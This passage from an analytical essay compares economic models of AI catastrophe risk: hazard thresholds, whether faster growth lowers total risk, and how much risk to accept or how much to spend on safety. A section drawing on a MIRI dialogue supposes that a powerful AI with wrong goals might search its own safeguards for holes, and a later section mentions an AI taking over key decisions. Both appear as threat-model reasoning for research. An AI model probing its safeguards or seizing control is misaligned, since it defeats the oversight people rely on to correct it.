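so the required knowledge rises with capability. This supports Carlsmith's claim that his picture works for any chosen standard of safety, but the threshold hides the risk that remains. A developer that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling of about 0.049 a month for a year would meet the standard throughout and still run a 45 percent risk of catastrophe.

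### A jump at the threshold, then a slope

Fudenberg and Koh's combination of the two approaches has a simple formula. If D = F − X is the distance by which capability exceeds the safety threshold, then

hazard rate = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

Here λ₀ is the size of the jump, and φ(D) starts at zero and rises with distance, at a constant or decreasing rate.

If λ₀ is 0.02 a month, φ(D) is 0.01 × D, and capability is 4 units beyond the threshold, the hazard rate is 0.06 a month. As safety research closes the gap, each of the first three units removes 0.01 from the monthly rate, the fourth removes 0.03, and further research removes nothing. The unit that closes the gap therefore removes the most hazard, whereas in the graded form each unit removes less than the one before it.

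Partial progress can matter even more if developers pause until safety catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cumulative hazard during such a pause is

H = (1/g) × ∫₀ᴰ λ(s) ds,

where g is the speed at which the threshold rises and λ(s) is the hazard rate at distance s. If g is half a unit a month, a 4-unit gap means eight months of waiting, a cumulative hazard of 0.32 and a 27 percent risk of catastrophe. If research has already closed half the gap, the wait is four months, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the risk is 11 percent. The smaller gap makes the wait both shorter and less dangerous per month.

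The jump and the slope also affect how developers behave. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the leading firm either slows down at once or races forever if there is only a jump. If there is only a slope, it may race for a while and then pause.

### The case for each form

The best reason to use a threshold is that some flaws stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. MIRI's dialogue describes programmers who fix every bug that ordinary testing reveals before releasing a product. The remaining holes appear only when somebody searches for them, and an attacker finds them first. A powerful AI with the wrong goals might search its own safeguards for holes too. Research that fixes only the visible failures would then make AI look safer without lowering the risk.

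This argument supports a steep curve more than a strict threshold. A system with three hidden holes is probably safer than one with three hundred, unless the attacker is good enough to find any hole that exists. Even according to the dialogue, it is reasonable to fix problems as they appear in software that can't destroy anything important.

The graded form fits better if failures are frequent and recoverable, so that developers learn from each one, or if an AI whose goals are nearly right does less harm than one whose goals are badly wrong. But Gan's formula grades only the probability of a catastrophe of fixed size. If better alignment makes failures smaller instead of rarer, the modeller must multiply that probability by a loss that also falls as safety knowledge grows. Carlsmith lists differences in severity among the complications his picture leaves out.

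A jump followed by a slope seems the most reasonable default when a modeller doesn't know which kind of failure matters more, but it adds two more quantities that nobody has measured, λ₀ and φ.

### Which research each form makes look worthless

| Form | Early research | Late research | Partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pass mark | Counts the same as late research | Counts in full if it meets the deadline | Worthless |
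| Unknown pass mark | Counts the same as late research | Counts in full if it meets the deadline | Worth the chance that they are enough |
| Graded hazard | Protects against all later danger | Protects only against the danger still ahead | Always lower the hazard, but barely lower the probability when danger is very high |
| Moving threshold | Builds a margin for later | Worthless after the crossing, if crossing is fatal | Make AI safe up to some level of capability |

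The entries for early research assume that old methods still work on new models.

In Gan's scenario, the graded form strongly favours pausing early. A month's pause at the start of the 18-month period, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power, reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117. A pause after month 15.9 increases the hazard, because the existing AI is by then dangerous to operate and there is little future danger left for new safety knowledge to reduce.

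That result concerns pauses. Late discoveries keep more of their value than late pauses do. Three quarters of the danger in the scenario comes after month 15.1, so a discovery made then protects against three quarters as much danger as one made at the start. Research looks worthless only in the last weeks, and only because Gan assumes the danger ends when AI reaches top-expert performance.

Early safety research can look less worthwhile if its results don't carry over to stronger models. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research. If knowledge loses half its value over the whole period, the best start for the pause moves from the beginning to month 2.1. If safety research also triples in productivity as capability rises, the best start is month 9.2. Even then, starting immediately lowers the probability of catastrophe by 44.8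 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for starting in month 9.2. Knowledge would have to lose much more of its value to make early research worthless.

The value of a partial solution depends most on which of the four forms is used. A method that fails on superintelligence has no value under a fixed threshold set at superintelligence. Under a moving threshold, the same method might make it safe to use a weaker AI that can do safety research, which is one of the intermediate goals that Carlsmith calls waystations. None of the four forms by itself allows a partial solution to do harm, but one could do harm if it led developers to deploy nearly safe systems sooner.

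### Testing whether a conclusion depends on the form

A reader can test a model's conclusion by fitting a different form to the same numbers. Suppose a paper claims that doubling the total stock of safety research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 50 percent. Three different models fit that claim: a graded model in which each doubling halves the hazard, an S-shaped curve on which each doubling triples the odds of success, and a safety threshold whose possible values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 16.

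| Total research | Hazard halves | Odds of success triple | Evenly spread pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 99.6% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Half of today's | 93.8% | 90% | 100% |
| Today's | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Twice today's | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times today's | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| Eight times today's | 16% | 10% | 0% |

All three forms give similar answers for four times today's research, so a case for moderate expansion doesn't depend much on which form is used. They differ more at the extremes. With the evenly spread pass mark, the problem is solved at eight times today's research, which would justify stopping there. The graded model still gives a 16 percent risk at that level, so it doesn't support stopping for that reason.

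Other conclusions need more specific checks. If a paper finds that late research is useless, the reader can extend the period of danger and see whether the result holds. If it finds that partial solutions are useless, the reader can add a slope beyond the threshold. If it finds that research hardly helps because the danger is so high, the reader can check whether the next few halvings of the hazard would help more than the first.

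## Whether faster technological growth raises or lowers total risk

Models with a deadline or a safety threshold usually favour delay, because researchers can use the extra time for safety work. Some economists who study long-run growth have reached the opposite conclusion. If the world already has dangerous technology, delay means living with the danger for longer, and faster progress may bring safety sooner. Which conclusion holds depends largely on whether safety progress speeds up when the rest of technology does.

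### How the growth models developed

The starting point is a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which people can spend on either consumption or goods that save lives. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, so extra life becomes relatively more valuable. They therefore shift spending towards safety, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. Jones also built a "Russian roulette" version, in which each new technology carries some chance of disaster and society may choose to stop developing technology.

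Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this work to catastrophes that threaten humanity as a whole. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, consumption creates the danger and safety goods, such as pollution control and laboratory protection, reduce it:

hazard rate = constant × (total consumption)^ε / (total safety goods)^β.

The difference ε − β determines how the hazard rate changes as the economy grows, if the share devoted to safety stays the same. If ε − β is 0.5 and the whole economy grows by 3 percent a year, the hazard rate rises by 1.5 percent a year and doubles in 46 years. If ε is smaller than β, the hazard rate falls towards zero.

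When people can change that share and the difference is moderately positive, the hazard rises and later falls, because richer people choose to spend more on safety. Economists call the same pattern in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth raises the danger at first but improves the odds of long-run survival. But if the difference is too large and returns to research diminish too quickly, catastrophe is unavoidable. In a popular article, *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner wrote less guardedly that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

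Philip Trammell, who had supervised the project, later joined Aschenbrenner as co-author, and they rebuilt the model. The 2024 versions drop the scientists, workers and population growth of the original and make the hazard depend on policy and a single level of technology. In one 2024 abstract, they wrote that acceleration typically lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. In a later abstract, they limited this claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technologies equally.

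By December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner were asking which growth rate minimises risk. They conclude that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety, but beyond it society has to trade one for the other. This is a weaker claim than "faster is safer", because it allows that technology may already be advancing too fast.

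### Why moving faster can lower total risk

Suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and that A rises without limit along a fixed path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard over time and then rewrite the sum over levels of technology:

H = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / v(A)] dA.

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and v(A) is the speed at which technology passes that level. The two integrals are equal because a small advance dA takes time dA / v(A). Technology passes each level once, and each level contributes its hazard rate times the time spent there. Doubling the speed at every level therefore halves the cumulative hazard.

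For example, suppose the world must pass through three levels of technology with hazard rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.005 a year, after which the danger is negligible. If each level lasts ten years, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.45, which gives a 36 percent probability of catastrophe. If each lasts five years, the cumulative hazard halves to 0.225 and the probability falls to 20 percent.

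Speeding up only the first level also lowers total risk, although it may appear to raise it at the time. If that level lasts five years instead of ten, the world reaches the most dangerous level, where the hazard rate triples, five years sooner. But the cumulative hazard falls from 0.45 to 0.40, because the world spends less time at the first level and just as long at the later ones.

The result requires the advance to be lasting. If technology jumps to the second level for one year and then falls back to its old path, the world swaps a year at 0.01 for a year at 0.03, which adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. A pause can lower risk even in this model, provided that the world later catches up completely with the old path. In that case, staying at the first level for an extra year reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.02.

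The effect of acceleration also depends on whether the cumulative hazard, H, is finite. If the hazard rate doesn't fall quickly enough as technology advances, H is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. A temporary acceleration doesn't change this, because it removes only a finite amount from H, but a permanent one might. For example, if the hazard rate were 1/A and technology, A, grew as 1 + t, catastrophe would be certain. If A grew as (1 + t)² instead, the cumulative hazard would be 1 and the chance of survival would be 37 percent.

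### Why permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain

If technology stops at a level with a hazard rate of h a year, the cumulative hazard after t years is h × t, which grows without limit. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is 37 percent over 1,000 years and less than 0.01 percent over 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than now, but the world would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

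This argument concerns a permanent halt. At the same hazard rate, a ten-year halt adds only about 1 percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, and less if people use the time to make existing technology safer.

The model also assumes that halting progress leaves the present danger in place. A commenter, riceissa, questioned this in the comments on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a forum post about the draft. Ord had estimated a 19 percent chance of existential catastrophe from human causes over the next century. Riceissa thought that stopping growth would cut this to between 0.3 and 4 percent, mainly by preventing unaligned AI. Trammell agreed that the model left out experiments that might go wrong, but replied that Ord's figure mostly reflects technologies that people have yet to develop. He guessed that if the current hazard were 1 percent a century,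 stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent, because most of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles.

Continued growth can raise risk over the next few centuries and still lower it over the whole future. Suppose that it carries Ord's 19 percent risk, a cumulative hazard of 0.21, and no danger afterwards. If growth instead halted permanently and the risk stayed at 0.8 percent a century, the same hazard would take about 2,600 years to accumulate. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries would prefer the halt, while someone who cares about the whole future would prefer growth. These figures are illustrative, and the comparison would change greatly if AI systems already in use accounted for much of the present danger.

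### When richer societies buy more safety

So far nothing in the model gives a reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. If A is the most that society could consume and x is the share it does consume, then

consumption C = A × x, and hazard rate = constant × A^a × x^b.

More technology raises the hazard if x stays fixed, and lowering x reduces it. The assumption that b is greater than a means that society can lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. Without it, survival would require consumption to shrink towards zero.

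The planner discounts the future and gets less from each extra unit of consumption as consumption rises. An extra unit is worth C^(−γ), where a higher γ means that its value falls faster. Once it becomes worthwhile to pay for safety, the planner cuts consumption until a further cut of 1 percent would cost as much as the safety it buys is worth. If W is the discounted value of civilisation's future, this means

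C^(1−γ) = b × hazard rate × W.

If γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so W eventually levels off and the hazard rate falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). The cumulative hazard is then finite, so survival is possible. With γ = 1.5, every fourfold increase in consumption halves the hazard rate. If γ equals 1, W keeps growing and the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level. In both of these cases, the cumulative hazard is infinite and survival is impossible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a γ above 1 consistent with the evidence from macroeconomics.

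Their simulation sets γ to 1.5, a to 1, b to 2, and both technological growth and the discount rate to 2 percent a year. It starts around 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible. At first the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year at about the present, a level they chose to match a figure by the economist Nicholas Stern, and peaks about 25 years later at nearly 0.2 percent. In the long run, technology still grows by 2 percent a year, but consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving from the present onward is about 65 percent.

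The planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, which seems odd. The authors attribute this to the formula and say that a small change to it would let safety spending begin while the hazard is still rising, without affecting the long run.

Acceleration lowers risk in two ways in this model. It shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future raises W, which makes safety worth more today. But the benefit can be small. If all technology jumped ten years ahead today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Safety measures that eliminated the hazard over the next ten years would help exactly as much, because the jump removes that same hazard. Halving the hazard for about 20 years would help roughly as much, and is surely easier to imagine as a policy than advancing all technology by a decade.

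Even growth that never stops can be too slow for survival to be possible. With the simulation's values, technology that grows in proportion to a power of time must grow faster than t⁵. Where survival is impossible, acceleration can bring the catastrophe forward. If γ is below 1, a world that stagnates at a low level of technology might last far longer than one that grows, though both eventually fail.

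### Step risk and the safest speed

All of this concerns state risk. To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate also depend on the speed of progress, v, raised to a power ζ. Since the time spent at each level is proportional to 1/v, the step risk from passing a level is proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, step risk does not depend on speed, which is a common assumption, as in Jones's Russian roulette model. If ζ is above 1, faster progress raises step risk.

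When a hazard is strictly convex in speed, each increase in speed adds more danger per year than the previous increase of the same size. Moving faster through a given number of technology levels then lowers the total state risk but raises the total step risk, so the best speed lies in between. For example, the state risk might be 0.01 a year and the step risk 0.04 × v² a year, where v is the number of levels that technology passes each year.

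| Levels passed per year | State risk per level | Step risk per level | Total per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

The total risk per level is 0.01/v + 0.04 × v, which is lowest when v is half a level a year. If the state risk were four times as high, the safest speed would double. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude more generally, in a passage quoted by 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), that strict convexity can make the safest growth rate finite, but that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Strict convexity does not guarantee a finite rate, because if the curve straightens out at high speeds, a large enough state risk may still favour going as fast as possible.

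If step risk is the only risk, stopping completely is safest, because the world never takes the later steps. With slow growth, the world still takes every step eventually, so total risk falls only if slower steps are safer.

Policy weakens the case for slowing down because faster progress makes the planner more cautious. Without policy, a brief acceleration lowers step risk only if ζ is below 1. Once the planner has begun to pay for safety, this limit rises to 1 + b/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of b and γ.

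The formula exaggerates this effect, as the paper acknowledges, because it treats safety measures as if they covered every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many biological experiments at once, but safety equipment protects only the laboratory that has it. AI safety has measures of both kinds. A general training method could make many models safer, while each new model still needs its own tests.

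### When safety progress keeps its own pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Let technology become more dangerous as it advances, and let safety improve with the calendar, whatever technology does:

hazard rate = A(t) × (1 + t)^(−2), with A(t) = (1 + t)^k.

The exponent k sets how fast technology grows. Multiplying the two terms gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)^(k−2), and adding it up over the whole future gives

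H = 1 / (1 − k) if k < 1, and H = ∞ if k ≥ 1.

Raising k from below 1 to above 1 therefore lowers the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. The danger grows well before k reaches 1. The following figures use a hazard scaled down to start at 0.1 a year.

| Growth exponent k | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 18% |
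| 0.75 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 100% |

When k is between 1 and 2, the hazard rate falls every year, but so slowly that catastrophe is still certain. Evidence that AI is becoming less dangerous each year would therefore not be enough to show that the long-run risk is limited.

The earlier result fails here because the hazard at a given level of technology now depends on when technology reaches it. With k = 0.5, technology reaches level 4 after 15 years. With k = 1, it reaches that level after 3 years and passes it eight times as fast. But safety has had much less time to improve, so the hazard rate at that level is 16 times as high, and passing it is twice as dangerous overall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides from January 2025 present the example under the heading of exogenous policy, meaning policy that does not respond to technology.

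AI race models, including Fudenberg and Koh's game and the deadline models, usually assume that slower capability progress doesn't slow safety progress. This is the main reason that slowing down lowers total risk in these models. In the growth models, speeding up lowers total risk largely because it also speeds up everything that makes technology safer, including society's willingness to pay for safety.

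Suppose that AI reaches a certain level of capability in four years instead of eight and passes through it twice as fast. Exposure to the state risk at that level halves, but safety researchers lose four years of work beforehand. If that work would have more than halved the hazard rate, the faster path is more dangerous. If a halving can take as little as 2.9 months, as in Gan's scenario, losing even a few months can outweigh the benefit of shorter exposure. The case for faster growth is stronger if more capable AI speeds up safety research.

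### Whether the danger will really fall

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a brief "time of perils" that will give way to lasting safety. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that high existential risk can reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe, because a later one may soon undo the gain. If the risk is 20 percent every century forever, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one. If the risk instead falls to almost nothing after this century, removing this century's 20 percent saves a fifth of the expected future. Advocates of reducing existential risk therefore need a reason to believe that the risk will fall.

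Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that others have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that risk will rise and then fall, and they offer the planner's growing demand for safety as a reason. They believe their current model withstands Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft. The model shows that risk can rise and then fall without any special assumption about future inventions. But this result requires γ above 1, safety spending that stays effective at every level of technology, and a planner who acts on the danger, so the model is better read as a list of conditions for lasting safety than as evidence that safety is coming.

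Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, criticized the model's use of a planner, which treats policy as a single decision by all of humanity. He thinks this assumes away nearly all of the problem. A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons aimed at its own people, yet countries built large arsenals. States and firms take dangerous steps because they fear losing to rivals, and they can keep doing so however rich they become.

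Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede much of this in their 2024 paper. They write that bad policy could reduce or even overturn the benefit of acceleration, cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley as an argument that actual policy is far from optimal, and call for research on the distortions. Their model allows any discount rate, so the planner can be impatient but never has to compete with anyone. Shulman's objection does not refute the change-of-variable result, which involves no planner. But on its own that result is grounds only for hoping that later technology will be safer, and the objection removes the main reason for that hope.

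Another weakness of these models is that they keep the exponents fixed throughout history. Aschenbrenner's ε and β, or their later counterparts a and b, describe how strongly consumption and safety measures affect the hazard. But a society could switch to safer kinds of consumption, which would lower ε, or a single invention could make safety measures much more powerful. Exponents estimated from past data would then be a poor guide to whether catastrophe is avoidable.

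Even someone who accepts the model may prefer to fund safety directly. Benjamin Todd asked in the forum discussion whether safety investment would do more good than faster growth if society spends far too little on safety. Aschenbrenner replied that he didn't know, but that safety spending might help only for a while, whereas even one year of slightly faster growth leaves people permanently richer and more willing to pay for safety. This concern applies less to safety research than to other safety spending, as long as the research remains useful for later technology.

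### What the growth models imply for AI

The December 2024 paper's result covers an equal acceleration of every technology that affects the hazard, so it doesn't support arguments against slowing AI. Speeding up AI alone changes the order in which technologies arrive, and AI could then reach a dangerous level before the defences that would otherwise have come first. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, nonetheless took the paper as support for the view that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all.

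Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technology. In their model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so someone who wants faster AI and permanently light regulation is rejecting the mechanism that makes growth safe.

The benefit of faster growth may also come too late to reduce the risk from AI. Riceissa noticed that in one of Aschenbrenner's graphs, faster growth increases the risk of extinction over the first 100 years, and the benefit comes later. Another commenter, Alex HT, accepted that if advanced AI determines the outcome within 50 to 100 years, the later benefit never arrives, though he added that different parameters could compress the whole curve into decades. In the 2024 simulation, growing wealth eventually lowers the hazard by 0.4 percent a year, which is far too slow to matter over the 18 months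 of Gan's scenario.

Riceissa also raised two arguments that safety would not keep up if growth accelerated. Wei Dai had argued that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and receives less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to correct this. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that unsafe AGI benefits more from extra computing power, and that work on it is easier to divide among many people. If they are right, general economic growth helps unsafe AGI more than safe AGI, and the example with independent safety progress describes AI better than the sector-neutral model does.

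The growth models still include a drawback of delay that deadline models leave out. If AI would reduce other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, postponing it prolongs them. Suppose those dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for today's total hazard, and that AI would eliminate them. A one-year delay then lowers the chance of surviving those dangers by about 0.1 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. The required reduction is much larger if the AI systems already in use are dangerous, because waiting also adds their state risk.

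## How much a society should spend on safety, and how much risk it should accept

In the growth models, people pay for safety once they are rich enough. The more immediate decisions for a planner facing advanced AI are how much risk to accept in return for the growth AI brings and how much to spend on lowering that risk. Charles Jones, whose 2016 model was the starting point for the growth literature, has written a paper on each.

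### How long to run a risky AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a planner chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Running it multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard rate. To keep the model simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume the new amount forever. One more year of running the AI is worthwhile as long as

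δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing from a year of consumption c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the wellbeing from one extra unit of consumption. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones assumes a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly 6 years of consumption. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year at a hazard of 1 percent a year, the planner should stop when v(c) reaches 10. Jones describes the hazard rates as "completely made up".

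How soon v(c) rises from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value in the growth models. If γ is 1, v(c) rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. The planner then stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk of extinction is 4 percent. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, the limit for v(c) is 5, which is below today's 6, so the planner never starts.

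Survival in the growth models requires a γ above 1, but not all the evidence supports such a value. In a discussion of Jones's work, the economist Danial Lashkari (2025) cites estimates of how the value of life rises with income that imply a γ of 0.3 to 0.8. With γ at 0.5 and a hazard of 1 percent, the planner never stops, although this makes extinction certain. In these models, γ has to describe both how people value extra consumption and how much extinction risk a society should take, and there is little reason to expect one number to fit both.

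Better safety can also make the planner accept more risk. If research cuts the hazard from 2 to 1 percent a year, a planner with γ = 1 goes from not using the AI to running it for 40 years, and the probability of extinction rises from zero to 33 percent. The planner prefers this outcome because consumption is higher.

### When AI also prevents ordinary deaths

In Jones's second version, AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction and then raises growth permanently from 2 to 10 percent a year. With γ at 2, the value of the future, in years of today's consumption, is

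value = 7 / (r + m) − 1 / (r + m + g),

where m is the yearly death rate and r is the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1 percent. The tolerable risk is the one at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as a future without AI.

| Future | Growth | Death rate | Value | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2% | 1% | 325 | – |
| AI raises growth | 10% | 1% | 342 | 4.9% |
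| AI brings infinite consumption at once | Infinite | 1% | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI raises growth and halves mortality | 10% | 0.5% | 458 | 29% |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little to it. Longer lives avoid that limit because they add more years at a high level of wellbeing. Jones's planner weighs a death from AI the same as a death from cancer and considers only the total number of deaths.

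This is also the most questionable part of the model, because it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, concludes that the two risks are equivalent only for purely selfish people. Someone who cares about descendants can partly insure against their own death by having children, but not against extinction.

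### The condition for safety spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given. It uses US agencies' $10 million value of a life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Jones also points out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

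These figures put a value on removing the risk. How much to spend depends also on how much risk each dollar removes. If x is spending, δ(x) is now the probability of extinction given that spending, and βV is the discounted value of surviving, the planner should spend until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the value of a dollar of consumption, and the right side is the value of the safety bought with the last dollar. If a life is valued at $10 million, the last dollar spent on safety per person must lower the probability of extinction by one in ten million.

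Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. Let L be the value of eliminating all the removable risk, and a the value of the safety bought by the first dollar. If a dollar of consumption is always worth the same, the best total spending is

spending / L = ln(a) / a if a > 1, and 0 if a ≤ 1.

The ratio peaks at 37 percent, when the first dollar buys $2.72 of safety. It falls beyond that point because very productive research needs less money.

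### Jones's figures, and a problem with their units

In Jones's baseline, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1 to 0.75 percent. The planner has a γ of 2, discounts at about 1 percent a year and gives no weight to future generations. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years.

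That conclusion doesn't follow from the inputs. The spending adds up to 1.58 years of income, which is about $88,000 a person even if yearly income is only $56,000, the amount the average American consumes. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error is that the model measures the value of survival in years of consumption but includes the yearly sacrifice only once, although people make it in each of ten years. The last column of the table includes all ten.

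| Change from the baseline | Published share of GDP a year | Safety bought by the first dollar, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
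| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | $1.55 |

After the correction, the best spending is zero in every row but the last, where it is about 5 percent of GDP. Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. The correction divides the benefit by ten, so the published shares for a ten-year period are right for risks ten times as large. The best spending is then 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. Risks of 5 and 10 percent are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

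The 10 percent case shows how the condition works. Spending can remove up to 5 percentage points of the risk, and spending a year's income would remove half of that. Jones values the life that the average person will have left in ten years at $7.5 million, or about $6.8 million after discounting. Spending the first 1 percent of a year's income, or $560 a person, lowers the risk by 0.035 percentage points, which is worth about $2,350, or about $4.20 for each dollar spent.

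After ten years of spending at 15.8 percent, the removable risk is down to 1.7 points, and another $560 buys safety worth about $790, or $1.40 per dollar. People are then consuming 15.8 percent less, so with γ at 2, a dollar of consumption is worth about 1.4 times as much to them as before. Another dollar is therefore worth the same whether it is spent on safety or consumed, so spending should go no higher.

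If safety spending is ten times less productive, the first dollar buys 42 cents of safety and the planner should spend nothing.

| Productivity of spending (10% risk) | Safety bought by the first dollar | Best share of income a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | $42 | 5.2% |
| As assumed | $4.23 | 15.8% |
| Half | $2.12 | 13.4% |
| A quarter | $1.06 | 1.5% |
| A tenth | $0.42 | 0 |

Halving the productivity of safety spending barely changes the optimal amount to spend, but halving it again reduces that amount to almost nothing. A productivity estimate that is accurate to within a factor of two could therefore be good enough or useless, depending on how close the first dollar of spending is to breaking even.

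### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. If γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit rises to 45 percent if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent if γ is 2.

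Jones's planner tolerates a 4.9 percent risk even with γ at 2, mainly because Jones places a lower value on life than Growiec and Prettner do. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and keeping their other inputs would raise the tolerable risk from 0.28 to about 16 percent, so anyone who cites the 0.28 percent figure has to defend the value of life behind it.

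They also calculate what complete safety would be worth if society can't stop AI. With γ at 1, where their value of life is much closer to Jones's, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Consumption that grows by 30 percent a year makes up this loss in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it seems. Even with only a 1 percent chance that the AI is misaligned from the start and a 1 percent chance that it fails later, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year.

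Growiec and Prettner conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety, but their model does not include how spending affects risk. Willingness to pay is the most a society should spend for complete safety. The right amount could be anywhere below that, including zero if spending does not reduce risk.

### Deciding without knowing what a dollar buys

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes. Jones assumes a figure, and Growiec and Prettner leave it out of their model. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, thought that suddenly spending $100 billion a year on safety might do harm, because many people in the field already accuse each other of making the risk worse.

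One way around the problem is to ask how much spending would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. In a 2025 talk, Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of US GDP. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. With Jones's assumed productivity, it would lower a 1 percent risk by only 0.0012 points, but a 5 percent risk by 0.006. The first $100 billion may well reduce risk by more than these estimates, because Jones's productivity figure is a guess about spending an entire year's GDP, and the cheapest ways to reduce risk should come first. A funder can at least argue about whether a particular programme would lower the risk by 0.003 points.

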